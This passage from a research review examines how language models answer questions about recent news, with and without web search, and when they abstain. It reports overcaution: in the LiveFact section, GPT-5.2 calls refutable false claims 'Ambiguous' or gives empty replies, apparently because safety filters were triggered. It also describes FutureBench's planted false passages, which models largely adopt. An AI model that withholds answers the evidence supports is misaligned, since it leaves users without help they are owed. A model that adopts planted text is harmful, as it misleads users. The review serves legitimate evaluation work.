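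Asking every question in both wordings makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model answers *n* fresh questions, each asked with and without a date, and abstains on only the dated version of *b* questions and only the undated version of *c* questions. The date then raises the abstention rate by (*b* − *c*)/*n*, with a standard error of √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. With 200 questions, *b* = 50 and *c* = 10, the effect is 20 percentage points, with a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 points.

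A model that abstains for several reasons might do so on 95 per cent of dated questions about recent events, 60 per cent of the same questions without dates, 40 per cent of questions about older facts it doesn't know and 5 per cent of questions about older facts it knows. Of the 95 points, general caution would account for about 5, the date for 35, and missing knowledge, recognised without a date, for the other 55. The rate for unknown older facts could be lower than 60 per cent because the model partly remembers them and so tries to answer, or because the undated questions about recent events still contained hints that the events were new.

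## What changes when the model can search

The chatbots that people ask about the news can usually search the web, so a question about events after their training tests something different. Abstaining is no longer always right, because the best reply depends on what the search returns. If a page gives the answer, the model should use it. If the search finds only old pages, the model should give the last known answer with its date, and if it finds nothing relevant, the model should abstain. A page may also be wrong, and a model with no training data about the event can hardly detect the error.

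### GPT-3 with a news search

For the open-book version of RealTime QA, Kasai and colleagues searched for each quiz question and gave GPT-3 the date, title and first two paragraphs of the top five articles. Over the year, GPT-3 answered 66.5 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly with these articles and 44.9 per cent without search. The improvement depended on recent text, since GPT-3 scored only 43.9 per cent when given passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead.

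Kasai and colleagues checked the free-text answers from the first six weeks and found 52 per cent correct. In 34 per cent of cases the search had failed to find the answer, and in 13 per cent GPT-3 had misread the articles. When the search failed, GPT-3 tended to give an outdated answer instead of abstaining. For the question about which head of state had just resigned, the search returned articles from 2021 about Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York, and GPT-3 named him. Without search it had named Shinzo Abe, which was also outdated.

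Accuracy fell eight points, to 58.4 per cent, when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. A model with the right article can check whether any of the listed answers matches it, which a closed-book model can't do. The drop suggests that GPT-3 sometimes chose an answer the articles didn't support, or rejected one they did support.

### FreshPrompt and the cost of checking premises

Vu and colleagues got much larger gains on FreshQA with a method called FreshPrompt. It sends the question to Google unchanged and collects the results, including extras such as the answer box and related questions. It then lists each result's source, date, title and a text snippet in a standard format, from oldest to newest. GPT-4 received five worked examples of reasoning from search results to an up-to-date answer, followed by the ten most recent results for the question.

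Search results raised GPT-4's accuracy under Strict grading from 28.6 to 75.6 per cent, and on fast-changing questions from 12.0 to 59.2 per cent. The gap between its Relaxed and Strict scores shrank from 17.8 to 2.2 points, which means that far fewer of its otherwise correct replies contained outdated or invented details. GPT-4 also did better with more results, scoring 61.4 per cent with one and 77.6 per cent with fifteen.

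Vu and colleagues also tried adding a sentence that told the model to check, before answering, whether the question had a valid premise. The table shows the effect under Strict grading.

| Accuracy with FreshPrompt (per cent) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with premise check | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with premise check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-premise questions | 36.3 | 59.7 | 71.0 | 77.4 |
| Questions with a valid premise | 62.5 | 27.1 | 77.1 | 74.2 |
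| All questions | 56.0 | 35.2 | 75.6 | 75.0 |

With the check, GPT-3.5 gained about 29 correct answers and lost about 133. It probably began to reject true premises, since its accuracy fell by half even on never-changing questions. By these figures, the check would raise GPT-3.5's overall score only if more than 60 per cent of the questions had false premises. For GPT-4 the break-even point is about 31 per cent, not far above the quarter of FreshQA questions that have false premises. The check therefore barely lowered the overall score of GPT-4, which was better at telling true premises from false ones.

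### Commercial chatbots on the day's news

Search-based answers have become far more accurate since then. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 14 days of news in February 2026. Each day, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 questions from the latest reports of each of six BBC services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish). Each chatbot answered all 2,100 questions with its own search tools, for a total of 12,600 answers.

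On average, 88.1 per cent of the answers were correct. The scores ranged from 69.0 per cent for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, to 95.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the questions. Grok 4 scored 95.0 per cent and GPT-5 scored 85.0 per cent. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since.

Multiple choice makes these scores higher than most users would see. On one day's questions, Suzgun and colleagues measured 86.9 per cent accuracy with answer options and about 71 per cent without. With search switched off, the models got 51 to 61 per cent of the American and Canadian questions right, against 20 per cent for random guessing. As with the earlier news quizzes, they could rule out some options, and some answers may not have been new.

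The main test also gave the chatbots no way to admit ignorance, since none of the five options was "I don't know" and a reply without a valid choice eventually counted as wrong. Three model judges attributed 581 of the 1,497 errors to searches that had found nothing relevant or too little. The chatbots should have abstained in those cases, and a test that allowed them to could have shown how often they recognized that their search had failed.

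In another 490 cases, the chatbot had found a related source that gave different details. The BBC's Hindi service reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language pages put the figure at 10 to 12 per cent, and the models relied on those pages. A model has little reason to abstain when it has found a clear answer to what looks like the same question. Such substitutions partly explain why accuracy was only 79.3 per cent in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other services. In answers to Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

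### Questions about the news with a false premise

In a smaller test, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions from four days of American and Canadian news and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question asks what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC had reported a figure of 53 per cent but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform.

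The four chatbots in this test scored between 88 and 96 per cent on the unaltered questions. The table shows their results on 100 altered ones.

| | Chose the right option | Pointed out or corrected the false detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 scored little better than the 17 per cent expected from random guessing, and it accepted the false detail in 64 per cent of the questions. Claude noticed the false detail far more often than it chose the right option. The wording of the sixth option may partly explain the gap. A model that has found out who really published the 53 per cent figure doesn't lack information, so it may explain the mistake and then choose "53%". That explanation would help a user more than a bare abstention.

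The scoring is also somewhat unclear. Suzgun and colleagues write that a model could succeed by either rejecting the premise or recovering the true facts, but elsewhere they equate a correct answer with abstaining. The test does show that a chatbot can be highly accurate on well-formed questions and still miss a false premise, but it is a less reliable measure of how often each model abstains when it should.

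### When the right page is within reach

A model can still give the old answer after a search returns the right page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, the latest stated cutoff among their models. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its own search tool, and allowed it to reply that it could not verify the answer.

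Excluding abstentions, Luna answered 93.5 per cent of plain questions correctly. Across all types of prompt, it opened no page in 53.6 per cent of its searches and relied on the snippets in the list of results. In one case, it had to check the claim that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, though Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site.

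Walters and colleagues then gave Luna and six open-model set-ups the same fixed search results. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent for answers that cited a page the model had opened. This doesn't prove that opening pages prevents errors, because models may open pages more often for some kinds of question. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the page itself, and none when the page was already in its prompt.

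Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, still endorsed 8 of 49 outdated claims when given the page. To see why, Walters and colleagues used questions about footballers who had changed clubs and estimated which answer ranked highest at each of the model's layers. In the failed cases, the new club ranked ahead at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few, so the page had affected the model's processing without changing its answer. Those prompts also contained a line that named the old club, so the old answer came from both the prompt and memory.

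Researchers disagree about where most errors with search arise. Suzgun and colleagues attribute over 70 per cent of them to retrieval. Hu and colleagues find that leading models fail mainly after retrieval. When they reran failed questions with only the pages that contained the answer, models often succeeded. The models often failed again when the other search results were added back, so the extra pages had misled them. The findings probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of questions. Few pages carry a detail that the BBC reported this morning, so finding one is the hard part. For a record or an office that has changed hands several times, the web holds many outdated answers alongside the right one, and the model has to choose among them.

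Search still helped a great deal in that study. On the 49 fast-changing FreshQA questions, GPT-5.4's correct answers rose from 34 to 42, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 21 to 39.

### False passages about later events

A model that knows nothing about an event depends entirely on what it reads about that event. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this dependence with questions from TiEBe, the set based on Wikipedia's pages of notable events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length, one supporting the correct answer, one supporting a planted false answer, and one containing neither answer. Of the 3,629 questions, 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' stated cutoffs.

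Lai and Huang compared two main prompts. In the baseline prompt, they told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, warned it that the passage could be wrong, and allowed it to abstain. In the "Verify" prompt, they told it to check first whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, and then to answer mainly from the passage or abstain. These are the results for the later events.

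| Per cent | Adopted the planted answer: baseline | Adopted the planted answer: Verify | Correct with the true passage: baseline | Correct with the true passage: Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6 | 60.9 | 71.6 | 56.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8 | 76.9 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4 | 89.0 | 82.7 | 63.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1 | 94.0 | 86.6 | 82.4 |
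| o4-mini | 80.5 | 94.2 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

The check made Claude 3.7 abstain more often. It stopped adopting the planted answer on 247 questions and abstained on 243 of them. But it also abstained on 290 questions that it had answered correctly from the true passage, so the check removed more correct answers than false ones. Llama and DeepSeek changed in the same way. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 mini still adopted more than 91 per cent of the planted answers.

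None of the six models got better at telling true passages from false ones. Under the baseline prompt, Claude accepted both at the same rate, and under Verify it accepted the false ones slightly more often. The passages came without a source and the false ones were coherent and plausible, so a person who had missed the news would probably believe them too. A good reply would attribute the answer to the passage, but the prompts required models to output only the answer. Adopting a planted answer is therefore weak evidence that a model misjudges its own knowledge.

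The models' own knowledge gave them some protection against planted answers about events they had learned about. GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7 per cent of the planted answers about events from 2020 to early 2024, compared with 92.0 per cent for the later events. The Verify prompt raised the figure for the older events to 74.8 per cent. In 552 cases, GPT-5.1 replaced a correct answer with the planted one. Another prompt, which warned of misleading passages and told the model to trust its own knowledge first, restored the correct answer in 546 of them.

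The instruction to rely mainly on the passage seems to make models adopt more planted answers. On 902 of the later questions, o4-mini adopted 82.3 per cent of the planted answers under the baseline prompt and 97.3 per cent when told to prefer the passage without checking it. It adopted 95.6 per cent when told both to prefer the passage and to check it. The instruction to check had a much larger effect on Llama and outweighed the instruction to prefer the passage. The prompts also differ in other wording, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of each instruction exactly. No person reviewed the model judge's labels, though a second model judge agreed with 92 per cent of a sample.

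### Too much caution with enough evidence

*LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured errors in the other direction. Models label claims about recent news as "Real", "Fake" or "Ambiguous", using evidence dated up to three days before an event, the day itself, or three days after it. "Ambiguous" is correct when the evidence doesn't settle whether the claim is true. The November 2025 edition has 4,392 claims about 737 events.

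GPT-5.2 was tested on 1,390 false claims that, according to the researchers, could be refuted with the evidence available on the day. It labelled 1,157 of them (83 per cent) "Fake". In almost all the other cases it failed to commit to a verdict, calling 147 claims "Ambiguous" and giving an empty reply to 83. It labelled only 3 "Real".

Some of this caution may have been reasonable. One claim was that an American diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 prisoners. GPT-5.2 labelled it "Ambiguous", with the explanation that the coverage didn't clearly confirm it. Xu and colleagues say the evidence contradicts the claim, but their dataset keeps only page titles, source names and dates, and a headline can rarely rule out a private demand. The researchers attribute the empty replies to safety filters triggered by sensitive subjects. If they are right, those 83 replies are a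 different kind of refusal and don't show whether GPT-5.2 recognised a lack of evidence.

### What an abstention rate with search measures

An abstention rate measured with search depends heavily on the search engine. Suppose a chatbot gets 100 fresh questions and its search finds the answers to 90. It answers those and abstains on 4 of the other 10, an abstention rate of 4 per cent. If a worse search engine found only 50 answers, the same behaviour would mean abstaining on 20 of the other 50, a rate of 20 per cent. In both cases the chatbot abstains on 40 per cent of the questions it should abstain on, those whose answers the search didn't find.

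To measure that 40 per cent, an experimenter has to record what the search returned for each question. The returned pages may also prompt the model to abstain. A model that abstains after reading a page that contains a statement that the question is impossible to answer may simply be repeating it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model judge to label whether a retrieved document contains evidence for abstaining, such as a statement of this kind.

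Even abstention after a failed search is only indirect evidence about the model's own knowledge, because a model can detect that a page lacks the answer without consulting its memory. A high closed-book abstention rate also doesn't guarantee caution with weak evidence. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96 per cent of LLMLagBench's closed-book questions about events after the model's last drop in accuracy. On LiveFact, with evidence from before the event, "Ambiguous" was the right label for 3,698 of the 4,392 claims, but Llama 3.3 labelled only 23.7 per cent of all claims correctly, so it got at most 28 per cent of the ambiguous ones right. The comparison is not exact, because judging a claim is a different task from answering a question.

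FutureBench's insufficient passages come closer to testing what a model knows, because the baseline prompt lets the model answer from memory when the passage doesn't help. Lai and Huang also asked every question without a passage, which shows how many each model could answer unaided.

| Per cent | Older events: no correct answer from memory | Older events: abstained with the insufficient passage | Later events: no correct answer from memory | Later events: abstained with the insufficient passage |
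|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59 | 31.6 | 98.7 | 62.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 47 | 14.7 | 98.2 | 64.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 40 | 6.1 | 95.2 | 27.0 |
| o4-mini | 38 | 7.8 | 90.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22 | 5.3 | 95.4 | 59.7 |

All five models abstained much more often on the later events, about which they knew almost nothing. Missing knowledge can't explain the whole increase. GPT-5.1 failed to answer 22 per cent of the older questions from memory but abstained on only 5.3 per cent of them when given the insufficient passage, so it abstained on at most a quarter of the older questions it couldn't answer. For the later events, it abstained on at least 58 per cent of the questions it couldn't answer. By the same calculation, the other four models also abstained on a higher share for the later events. As in the closed-book tests, the models may have reacted to recent dates, or partial memories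 of older events may have encouraged them to guess.
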